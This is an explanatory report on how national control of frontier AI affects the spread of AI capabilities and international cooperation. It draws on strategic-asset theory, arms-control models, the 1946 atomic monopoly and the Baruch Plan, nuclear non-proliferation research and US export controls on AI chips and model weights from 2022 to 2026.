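# How National Control of Frontier AI Affects the Spread of Capabilities and International Cooperation

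## How states judge an AI capability strategic, and how capabilities spread

National control of frontier AI means that a government steers who may build, hold or use the most capable AI systems, for its own security or advantage. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 these include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Private companies built them all as commercial products, but governments increasingly treat them as strategic assets. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to obtain a government export licence before giving its two strongest models to any foreign person. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes advanced AI as having changed from commercial software into a strategic national asset.

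That change of status raises the questions of whether control keeps a capability from spreading and whether it makes agreement between rival governments easier or harder.

### What a frontier model rests on

Developers make a model by running very large amounts of text, images and code through a network of numbers and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. The finished numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and offers access through its own service, whereas anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

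Building frontier AI takes compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them), data, talented people, and ideas about how to train. Compute is the most visible of these inputs and is very concentrated. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the United States and China account for about ninety per cent of the computing power that develops and runs frontier systems, and staying at the frontier costs between two and three and a half times as much each year as the year before. The paper calls these two countries producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states. A middle power has substantial resources but no frontier developer, so it counts as a dependent state even if it is rich.

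*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) adds electricity and water to the list, because chips need power and cooling. In its model, a diagram of causes and feedbacks, each input is a capacity that takes time to build, and the delays differ between inputs. A country with plenty of chips can still be held back by a shortage of electricity. The diagram leaves out improvements in training methods, a considerable omission for studying how capabilities spread, because better methods get more out of the same hardware and are easier to transfer than physical infrastructure such as power stations.

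### Ding and Dafoe's measure

Officials have long called goods and technologies "strategic" without agreeing on what the word means. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a rough formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the share of its costs and benefits that falls on anyone other than the company or military branch making the decisions. When that share is large, the decision-makers will invest too little or take too much risk from the nation's point of view. Nationalization, the third factor, measures how rivalrous the externality is, meaning how far one nation benefits or suffers while its competitors do not. The term does not refer to public ownership here. Basic medical research has large external benefits, but they reach all countries, so it scores low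 on nationalization.

The factors are multiplied because each is necessary. If they were added, a very high score on one could make up for a zero on another, so an asset could rate as strategic without meeting all three. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry platoons, but most nations can easily build or buy one, so it needs no attention from a head of government. A brewing technique with a steep learning curve would keep competitors out of the market, but national power does not depend on brewing. ITER, a fusion project of 35 nations, is important and almost impossible for a newcomer to copy, but its gains will spread across countries, which pushes the third factor towards zero.

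Ding and Dafoe observe that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if states already bear all the costs and receive all the benefits. The formula therefore measures how much an asset needs attention from a state's top leaders that markets and the armed services would not give it on their own, rather than how dangerous the asset is.

Externalities take three forms, each producing a different kind of strategic asset. Cumulative assets have high barriers to entry because experience, scale or an early start compounds. Aircraft engines are the standard example, since Chinese firms have lagged behind the leading producers even with state support. Infrastructure assets improve the performance of a whole economy or military, but no single firm or service gains enough to invest properly in them. The German navy, for example, began work on radar early but did not share what it knew with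 the air force. When British bombers raided Germany two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them but no fighters went up. Dependency assets have few suppliers and few substitutes, which leaves buyers vulnerable to a cut-off. In the First World War, a British blockade stopped Germany's imports of Chilean nitrates, which were used to make explosives.

One asset can belong to all three kinds. Advanced chips do, because few firms can afford to make them, they improve everything electronic, and a buyer cut off from them has almost no other supplier. AI does too, though Ding and Dafoe consider infrastructure the most central of the three because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. They thought dependency, especially the supply of hardware, was getting disproportionate attention. The three can also conflict. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American firms held about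 half the world market for chipmaking equipment. Refusing to sell it to China would exploit China's dependence, but it could also give revenue and experience to competitors in Europe and Japan.

An example with invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes the arithmetic concrete.

| Asset (all scores invented) | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office chatbot | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.036 |
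| Model that finds software flaws | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.448 |
| Advanced chips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.648 |

The chatbot is useful, but its buyers pay for most of what they get, and companies abroad can buy something similar. Multiplying its scores gives about one eighteenth of the chips' result, whereas adding them would give more than two fifths. The flaw-finding model's developer, by contrast, does not bear the harm if a customer uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, and a government can use a flaw it knows about against another government until someone repairs it.

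Many of these scores are open to dispute. Someone who sees AI as infrastructure would give the chatbot a higher externality score, arguing that office software changes how a whole economy works. The scores also change over time. If a foreign company published the weights of an equally good flaw-finding model, importance and externality would stay the same, but nationalization would drop from 0.7 to perhaps 0.2, and the product would fall from 0.448 to 0.128. Ding and Dafoe argue more generally that an asset's strategic level is not intrinsic to it and depends, among other things, on how fast technology crosses borders. A state that never reviews its choice of strategic assets will therefore end up protecting technology that is already widely available.

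States also misjudge which technologies are strategic. During the American rivalry with Japan in the 1980s, the Department of Commerce reported a trade deficit in "high-tech" industries, a category that included scales and cash registers. Counting high-tech products instead of industries turned a $17 billion deficit for 1985 to 1988 into a $3.5 billion surplus. Meanwhile, defence planners overlooked rayon fibre, which missiles and rockets required, until its only American producer announced in 1988 that it was closing. Ding and Dafoe argue that officials focused on how useful a technology was and seldom considered whether it needed state intervention. They do not claim that classifying technologies better would have changed the outcome of the rivalry, since many other factors were involved.

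### The ladder of appropriation

Once a government judges a privately built capability strategic, it has to gain some control over it. Appropriation covers every means of doing so, and these means can be roughly ranked.

Persuasion is the weakest form of state control. Officials ask a company to share something, delay it or hold it back, and the company may decline. In procurement, the state buys from the company and writes its demands into the contract. Licensing makes a particular act, such as an export or a release, unlawful without permission. Compelled access requires the company to provide test results, use of the model or the weights themselves. Ownership is the strongest form, in which the state buys the developer or runs the project itself.

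The levels of government control overlap in practice. Executive Order 14110, which a later administration revoked, required American companies to share the results of safety tests on large models with the government, so it compelled access, but only to information. Procurement looks like an ordinary sale, but *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) stresses that in national security the government is not just another buyer, and its power to refuse a licence gives it unusual leverage. Close to full state control, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a single development project under direct government control, which would not require literally nationalizing the companies but could have much the same effect. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work.) In the nuclear precedent, the state had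 full control from the start. The Manhattan Project was a government programme, and no private actor has ever had permission to develop nuclear weapons.

A higher level of control does not always give a state more of what it wants. Procurement lets the government use a capability but does not stop others from getting it. An export licence may keep a model from foreigners without giving the government any use of it. A state that wants both exclusive possession and full use has to combine several levels of control or adopt the highest, where it takes on the cost of running the project and the risk of running it badly.

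### How a capability gets out

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to new holders or users, whether or not the controlling state wants it. Proliferation is diffusion to actors that state wants to exclude. The same event can be both, as when a published model helps an ally's hospitals and a rival's intelligence service.

States can best obstruct the spread of AI capabilities by restricting access to chips, because chips are physical objects and few factories can make the most advanced ones. Such restrictions are only partly effective. A chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) points out that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek kept building competitive models despite American restrictions on advanced semiconductors.

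Weights are harder to control because they are a file. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* notes that, unlike nuclear capability, they can travel around the world within hours. A state can require strong security against theft and forbid its own companies to publish weights, but it cannot recall copies already made or control what companies in another producer state release.

Paid access to a closed model spreads the use of a capability without giving customers the model itself. A developer can cut off this access by refusing customers, but it may not be able to do so selectively. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the two models off for everybody. Access also allows distillation, in which someone puts many questions to a strong model and trains another model on its answers to copy part of its ability. A developer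 can watch for customers who do this, but some of the model's ability can still be copied from its answers as long as it is on sale.

Ideas spread through people and publications. Visa rules, employment contracts and secrecy laws slow the movement of staff, and a government can classify unpublished research, but it cannot take back what is already in print or what people already know. It is less certain how much knowledge one departing engineer takes along. Ding and Dafoe cite work on stealth fighters, where the necessary knowledge is held collectively by organisations, so a rival could not get it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. Applications that draw directly on open civilian research, such as image recognition, should spread much faster than complex weapon systems that contain AI.

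Independent discovery is the only way capabilities spread that no state can block. If a method works and the inputs are available, somebody else will find it. An internal Google memo leaked in 2023 said the leading laboratories had "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stopped one from overtaking another.

Tests of open-weight models can partly measure how far a sensitive capability has already spread by these routes. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole intrusion once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test of 41 recent browser flaws, the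 most serious possible result was full control over what code the target runs. The best closed models achieved this on about twenty of the flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the gap would have been smaller for ordinary customers. Control therefore still protects the closed models' lead, although anyone can download Kimi K3 and use the capability it already has.

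### When rivals can agree

A state that cannot keep a capability to itself may prefer arms control, an agreement between rivals to limit the making, holding or use of a weapon or dangerous technology. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why rivals almost never save the expense of an arms race by agreeing to the outcome it would produce, though in principle they could. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state can prove it is not cheating by letting its rival inspect. They therefore also ask why states refuse such openness.

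They model one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. Let τ be the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt to arm, λ the chance that the attempt succeeds within a given period, and k what it costs. S is the surplus that a deal creates over what the two sides would have if it collapsed, and δ, a number below 1, is the weight they put on the future. W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapon, and V what it would get if the deal broke down and the other side punished it. A deal can hold only if

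δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is the reward for compliance, weighted by the chance of losing it. A state that cheats loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, because the new weapon is then visible, or if the attempt fails and monitoring reveals it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus the expense. The faster a state can arm, and the more the weapon would change the balance of power, the larger τ has to be. This minimum level of openness is called the transparency requirement.

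A deal can also allow only so much inspection, because inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons learn where its doors are. Past a certain point, the inspecting state would gain more by using what it has learned, to attack or to arm, than by keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. If the minimum inspection a deal needs is below this limit, some level of inspection suits both sides. Otherwise no deal is possible, however much both would save. The model implies that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

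Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's hardest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed that the United States would use the findings to help overthrow its government. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit the building of capital ships, which spies could count without inspectors, but failed to limit armies and air forces. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of all global arming over two centuries. The trade-off is evidently more than a curiosity, though it did not necessarily cause all of that arming.

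In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask what makes the trade-off mild or severe for a given technology. Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so that fact alone explains little. They coded 24 armament technologies on two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else an inspector would see.

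| | Narrow range of uses | Built into much of the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after about 1970 | Inspection reveals too much, but states can often rely on their own intelligence: warships |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Deals need intrusive inspection, which states can tolerate: nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no working agreements: cyber weapons, drones, satellites after about 1970 |

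The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time, as rockets and satellites show. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded extensive inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos while space rockets still flew from open pads. American negotiators dropped the demand, and agreements followed. With satellites, the two uses became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons produced no agreement.

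On this account, AI belongs in the dead zone because the evidence of military purpose lies deep inside a system's code and the same systems are used across the rest of a country's activities. Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles insurmountable and suggest that states try to govern behaviour instead of capabilities. Their 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is a little more hopeful. It argues that governments chose to build silos so that missiles would survive an attack, and could likewise choose to put military AI on separate hardware and networks or mark it with a verifiable digital signature. The chapter proposes that a "cartel" of leading states and companies set such standards. The proposal is still a sketch, and members would be tempted to leave a few military systems unmarked because inspectors would struggle to tell them from civilian ones.

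### Two expectations about state control

These theories support opposite forecasts of what happens to diplomacy when a state takes hold of its frontier developers.

The hopeful forecast is that national control makes agreement easier by reducing the number of parties that must agree. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, though it adds that rising costs would concentrate the field anyway. A government that controls its developers can also carry out an agreement without first persuading several corporate boards. The cartel idea relies on similar reasoning, since cartels work best among a few producers with similar interests.

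The trade-off between transparency and security supports the more pessimistic forecast. Coe and Vaynman compare two states. In the first, civilian firms own the sites to be inspected, and a free press already reports on most of what goes on. In the second, the military owns the sites. Inspection harms the second state's security far more, because its sites are near other secrets. A government that moves AI development from company offices into classified facilities becomes more like the second state. The move would also weaken the assumption in the Kreps and colleagues chapter that rivals will see breakthroughs coming because private companies have commercial reasons to announce them.

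Both mechanisms could operate at once, so that a treaty needs fewer signatories but each inspection becomes harder. A lot depends on how much control a state has taken. An export licence leaves a laboratory a civilian site, while state ownership may turn it into a restricted military one. Having one national project per country keeps the number of signatories small only if nobody outside the treaty can build or download the same capability. National control could make military and civilian systems easier to tell apart if it kept them separate, but would make this harder if it drew civilian laboratories into the defence establishment.

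It is difficult to tell which forecast is right from results alone, because governments tend to seize a technology when they already distrust their rivals, and that distrust would make agreement unlikely whoever owned the laboratories. If talks fail after a state takes control, the failure is therefore weak evidence that state control caused it. The terms negotiators refused and the reasons they gave are better evidence. Refusing because there were too many developers to bind would support the first forecast, while refusing because secrets were too valuable to show an inspector would support the second.

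## The American atomic monopoly and the failed plan for international control

The atomic bomb is the precedent people cite most often when they discuss national control of AI. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it offered, on conditions, to give up that monopoly to an international body, but the Soviet Union refused. Historians know a good deal about the terms and the motives, though less about the Soviet side. The case therefore offers some evidence on whether state control makes agreement easier, because fewer parties have to be bound, or harder, because each party has more secrets to protect.

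### How the monopoly came about

Physicists around the world knew by the start of the Second World War that an atomic bomb was theoretically possible. Britain began the first concerted programme but had more urgent uses for its resources (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Britain moved its experts into the American Manhattan Project as a junior partner. The project began in late 1941 and tested a bomb in July 1945.

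In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against third parties or share information about it with them only by mutual consent. Scientists working on the same problems in the two countries were to exchange everything they knew, but the agreement left sharing on the design and operation of large plants to case-by-case arrangements. Churchill also let the president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get after the war. A year later, the two leaders put in writing that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it.

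A State Department memorandum by Arneson, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, traces how this partnership broke down. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and wanted American know-how. American officials hesitated to help build them in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. They also argued that a new agreement would have to go on the United Nations' public register of treaties, which might upset the talks on international control. Truman told Prime Minister Attlee that the promised cooperation covered only basic science.

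American officials had already turned Britain down when Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that August. The Act is at the top of the ladder of appropriation, which is outright ownership. It made a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of every plant that could produce a bomb's worth of fissionable material, meaning uranium or plutonium able to sustain a chain reaction. The Commission also took ownership of all such material in the country and had to compensate previous owners. Companies could still run the plants under contract. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material, and required inventors to report such inventions.

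The Act controlled information just as strictly. "Restricted data" covered everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, until the Commission cleared it for publication. Anyone who passed on such data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also banned exchanging information with other nations, including Britain, about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. But Congress left room for a treaty by providing that any part of the Act that conflicted with a later international agreement would lapse.

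### How long the monopoly lasted

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Many officials preferred a longer estimate. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the precision industry and the high-grade uranium ore it needed. The United States was secretly trying to corner the world's supply of that ore. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

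Espionage helped the Soviet programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, passed on information from inside the Manhattan Project. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two, so without it their first test would have come in about 1950 or 1951. They also learned from the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the project that the American government released days after Hiroshima. The government published it partly because Groves wanted to justify the project's cost and define what people could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The first edition mentioned an unforeseen "poisoning" that had troubled the reactors at Hanford. Groves had the passage cut from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and noticed the omission.

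Refusing to share information with Britain did not stop its programme either. A small group of ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The American programme, meanwhile, was running short of uranium ore, because the two countries had split new supplies equally since July 1946 and Britain's share was piling up unused. Under a new understanding in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, though Arneson notes that the 1946 Act kept these exchanges narrower than the British wanted. Congress allowed some further sharing in *Public Law 235* (1951) and in a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954. The ban had made Britain repeat work it had helped to begin. The two governments signed an agreement restoring cooperation on weapons in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the United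 States had little left to withhold.

### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the public power administrator David Lilienthal to study international control. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its consultants. The committee's report, completed in March, started from the view that inspection alone would not be enough. It proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, refinery and plant with a military use. Nations could keep their own power stations under licence and inspection, and the Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel. Experts of the time believed that such fuel could not be used in a bomb, but denaturing is not technically possible.

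International ownership would have made cheating easier for inspectors to recognise, because any national plant for making fissionable material would have broken the rules, even if its purpose was civilian. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be left far behind if the system collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on transparency and cooperation for enforcement rather than immediate punishment. Once the Authority existed, the United States would have handed over information and facilities in stages, and its bombs last.

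Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present an American plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He kept the Authority but changed much else. Private firms would do the mining and refining. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that reversed the order.

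| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | The Authority owns raw materials and all dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous activities only | No international ownership |
| **Checks** | The Authority runs dangerous plants and inspects the rest | Similar, but beginning with a survey of resources | A committee under the Security Council |
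| **Penalties** | Little emphasis on punishment | Swift punishment, with no veto | National laws set the penalties; the veto remains |
| **Order** | American bombs go last | Soviet Union reveals its resources early; American bombs go late | States destroy all bombs within three months of the treaty taking force |

In December 1946 ten members voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The commission lingered until 1952 (Signore Galilei, *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes*, 2026).

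### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of concessions was the most obvious problem. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up almost nothing. *Pravda* asked why the United States should be free to keep making bombs during most of the process.

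Inspection posed a more basic danger to the Soviet Union because it would have revealed where the country's atomic facilities were. American planners did not know their locations and had great difficulty choosing targets, while several American generals and commentators were arguing for a preventive attack. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any level of monitoring could have satisfied both governments. Soviet officials also expected an international authority to be American in practice, because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations.

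The argument over the veto drew much attention but probably mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council's rules were.

Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. Many American officials regarded the bomb as "the winning weapon" and expected to stay ahead in any arms race. By mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in the talks and was continuing them for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks would have failed even without some of these causes.

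Two governments could have settled the matter, so the number of parties was clearly not the difficulty. The Soviet objections to inspection fit the pessimistic forecast better, but American state ownership did not cause them, because inspection threatened Soviet secrets. The monopoly did make American officials less willing to bargain, because they overestimated how long it would last. It also meant that any sequence of steps would leave one side exposed, because only the United States had bombs to give up. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a fair exchange would have been easier to find if the two powers had been equal in both nuclear and conventional strength.

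### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

During the 1950s the American government stopped hoarding atomic technology and began trading it for promises. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian facilities but does not own the world's uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, built on this. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In return, Article 4 recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and states that already had nuclear weapons promised to work towards disarmament. Historians writing for H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) find this account too tidy, and describe the United States and the Soviet Union as colluding against new nuclear powers from motives that were far from noble.

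Although the rival powers could not agree to give up their own bombs, they agreed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep bombs from others. The treaty's civilian side gave them a means of enforcement, because most power reactors depend on a small group of foreign suppliers. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counts thirty-one countries with working nuclear energy programmes but only twelve that make fuel rods for the most common reactor type. From 1978 the United States exported nuclear goods only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their facilities, and the main group of supplier states adopted the same rule in 1992. The treaty has a weakness in Article 4, whose right to peaceful nuclear energy can also cover plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel. Either kind of plant can produce material for a bomb, and Iran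 cited Article 4 to defend its programme.

### Whether nuclear assistance spreads the bomb

If civilian help leads to weapons, the treaty's bargain partly undermines its own purpose. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) examined the most dangerous kind of help, using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. It counted assistance as sensitive if a state received help designing or building weapons, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Twelve countries had received such assistance by 2000, beginning with China from the Soviet Union in 1958 and Israel from France in 1959.

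Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the chance that a state without the bomb will acquire it at a given time. After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, he found that states that received sensitive nuclear assistance had roughly eight times the risk of states that did not (coefficient 2.093). Industrial capacity multiplied the risk about thirtyfold.

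These figures rest on few cases. Nine countries acquired the bomb in the period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. Suppliers may also choose to help states that were determined to get a bomb anyway. Kroenig tried to deal with this by comparing recipients with similar non-recipients, which raised the estimate to more than 1,200 per cent. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338 per cent. The result also held when each of the three countries was removed in turn. Matching cannot correct for differences in determination that nobody measured. The direction of the effect still looks fairly secure, though its size looks uncertain.

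Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, concluded more broadly that no civilian nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". Using more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, he found that countries receiving such assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk.

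Miller disputes the link between civilian nuclear power and weapons. He looked at power reactors instead of agreements, because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a plant. In any year from 1954 to 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25 per cent for other countries. When Miller also counted countries with reactors under construction, the chance was 0.51 per cent, compared with 0.20 per cent for the rest, but most of that gap disappeared once he accounted for wealth and industry. Among the countries that sought weapons, four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one.

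Miller's explanation is that a nuclear power programme gives a state skills but also makes it easier to watch and to punish. Foreign suppliers visit, intelligence agencies have sites to observe, and sanctions can cut off fuel. States that hide all their nuclear work avoid this. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to build a bomb, but Iraq was turning to enrichment, largely unnoticed. Miller admits that weapons programmes are too rare for precise estimates, so he could have missed a modest effect.

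Kroenig's and Miller's findings are compatible, because Kroenig left power reactors out of his definition of sensitive help. Together, they suggest that exporting the means to make bomb material is dangerous, while exporting reactors under safeguards adds much less risk. Fuhrmann's finding is harder to reconcile with theirs, because the agreements he studied cover everything from training to research reactors, including help to countries that never came to depend on foreign fuel and so had less to lose.

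### How far the comparison with AI holds

Zaidi and Dafoe list five ways in which early nuclear technology resembles AI and eleven in which the technology or its setting differs. Both technologies depend on rapidly advancing science and have led great powers to compete. As in the 1940s, a leading state could easily misjudge how long its lead will last, and the leader and follower in any staged agreement would have to settle who gives up what first.

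Government ownership like that of 1946 would be much harder to repeat with frontier AI. Congress mostly transferred property that the government already had, and the law closed no existing industry, since no reactor supplied a power grid until 1954. Private companies build frontier AI, and customers already depend on it. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, add that ordinary people use AI every day on ordinary devices, while only specialists handle the inputs of nuclear technology, and that software and data are easy to copy and steal. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors after Fuchs gave it knowledge, but someone who steals model weights already has the finished product.

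Chips are the nearest equivalent of fissionable material, but the comparison is limited. A bomb needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium regardless of its designers' skill, while better training methods let developers do more with the same chips. The attempt to corner high-grade uranium also rested on a wrong estimate of what the Soviet Union could find at home, and chip controls could rest on a similar mistake. An AI agreement would be harder to verify because states can detect a nuclear test from abroad, but training a model gives no comparable signal.

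Some writers want to revive the idea of an international monopoly for AI, but Signore Galilei concludes from Baruch's failure that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible. The later nuclear bargain suggests one form this could take. Supplier states sold reactors and fuel but withheld enrichment technology. A state with frontier developers could similarly let foreigners use closed models and cut off any customer who broke the terms. The threat of a cutoff worked for reactors because few countries could supply the fuel, but it would do little to deter a customer who could download an open-weight model of similar ability.

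## United States controls on AI chips and model weights, 2022 to 2026

American officials chose to control AI through chips, a bottleneck like the one nuclear suppliers had used. Chips are physical goods made by very few companies, and a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of them.

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst and critic of the controls, traces them to two ideas. Researchers worried about AI misuse had proposed restricting computing power to limit what dangerous actors could build. Officials around Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, were looking for "choke points", technologies that China needed and could not replace. Triolo argues that the researchers' idea first applied to any malicious actor and narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022.

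### The rules of 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them, a measure that counts as licensing on the ladder of appropriation.

Chips made abroad, including in Taiwan, also need an American licence if American technology or equipment was used to make them. Triolo says this requirement drew Japan and the Netherlands, which make chipmaking machines, into the dispute against their will.

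Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could keep selling to China by designing chips that fell just below the limits, so the Bureau of Industry and Security kept revising those limits. It changed the performance thresholds in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 2023 it also required licences for chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A later rule left exporters unsure whether this requirement still applied, and the bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to more chipmaking tools and many more Chinese companies. In April 2025 the government blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy the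 earlier rules, but it reversed that decision within months.

### The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion

Despite controls aimed at China, Chinese companies could still get chips through third countries. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide licensing system. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the framework's three tiers.

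| | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tier 1** | 18 close allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom | Almost no limits | Companies from these countries could store them in secure facilities |
| **Tier 2** | Most of the world | Capped, with ways to raise the cap | Only Tier 1 companies could store them there, under strict security |
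| **Tier 3** | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Banned | Banned |

A Tier 2 country could raise its cap by reaching an agreement with the American government. Companies could also build above the caps if they met security standards and reported on their operations, but those from Tier 1 had to keep 75 per cent of their AI computing power in Tier 1 countries. The aim was to let other countries use American chips while keeping most of the largest data centres among allies.

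The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) exempted small orders from its caps, up to a total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million per buyer each year. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the exemption allowed each buyer about 1,700 H200s a year. That would be plenty for a university but far too few to train a frontier model.

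The framework also contained the first American export control on model weights. It created a new classification, 4E091, for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The control extended to weights that foreign companies produced in data centres using controlled chips, and to modified versions of controlled weights. The bureau warned cloud companies that they might be helping to break the law if they trained such a model for a customer from outside the allied group and the customer then took the weights abroad.

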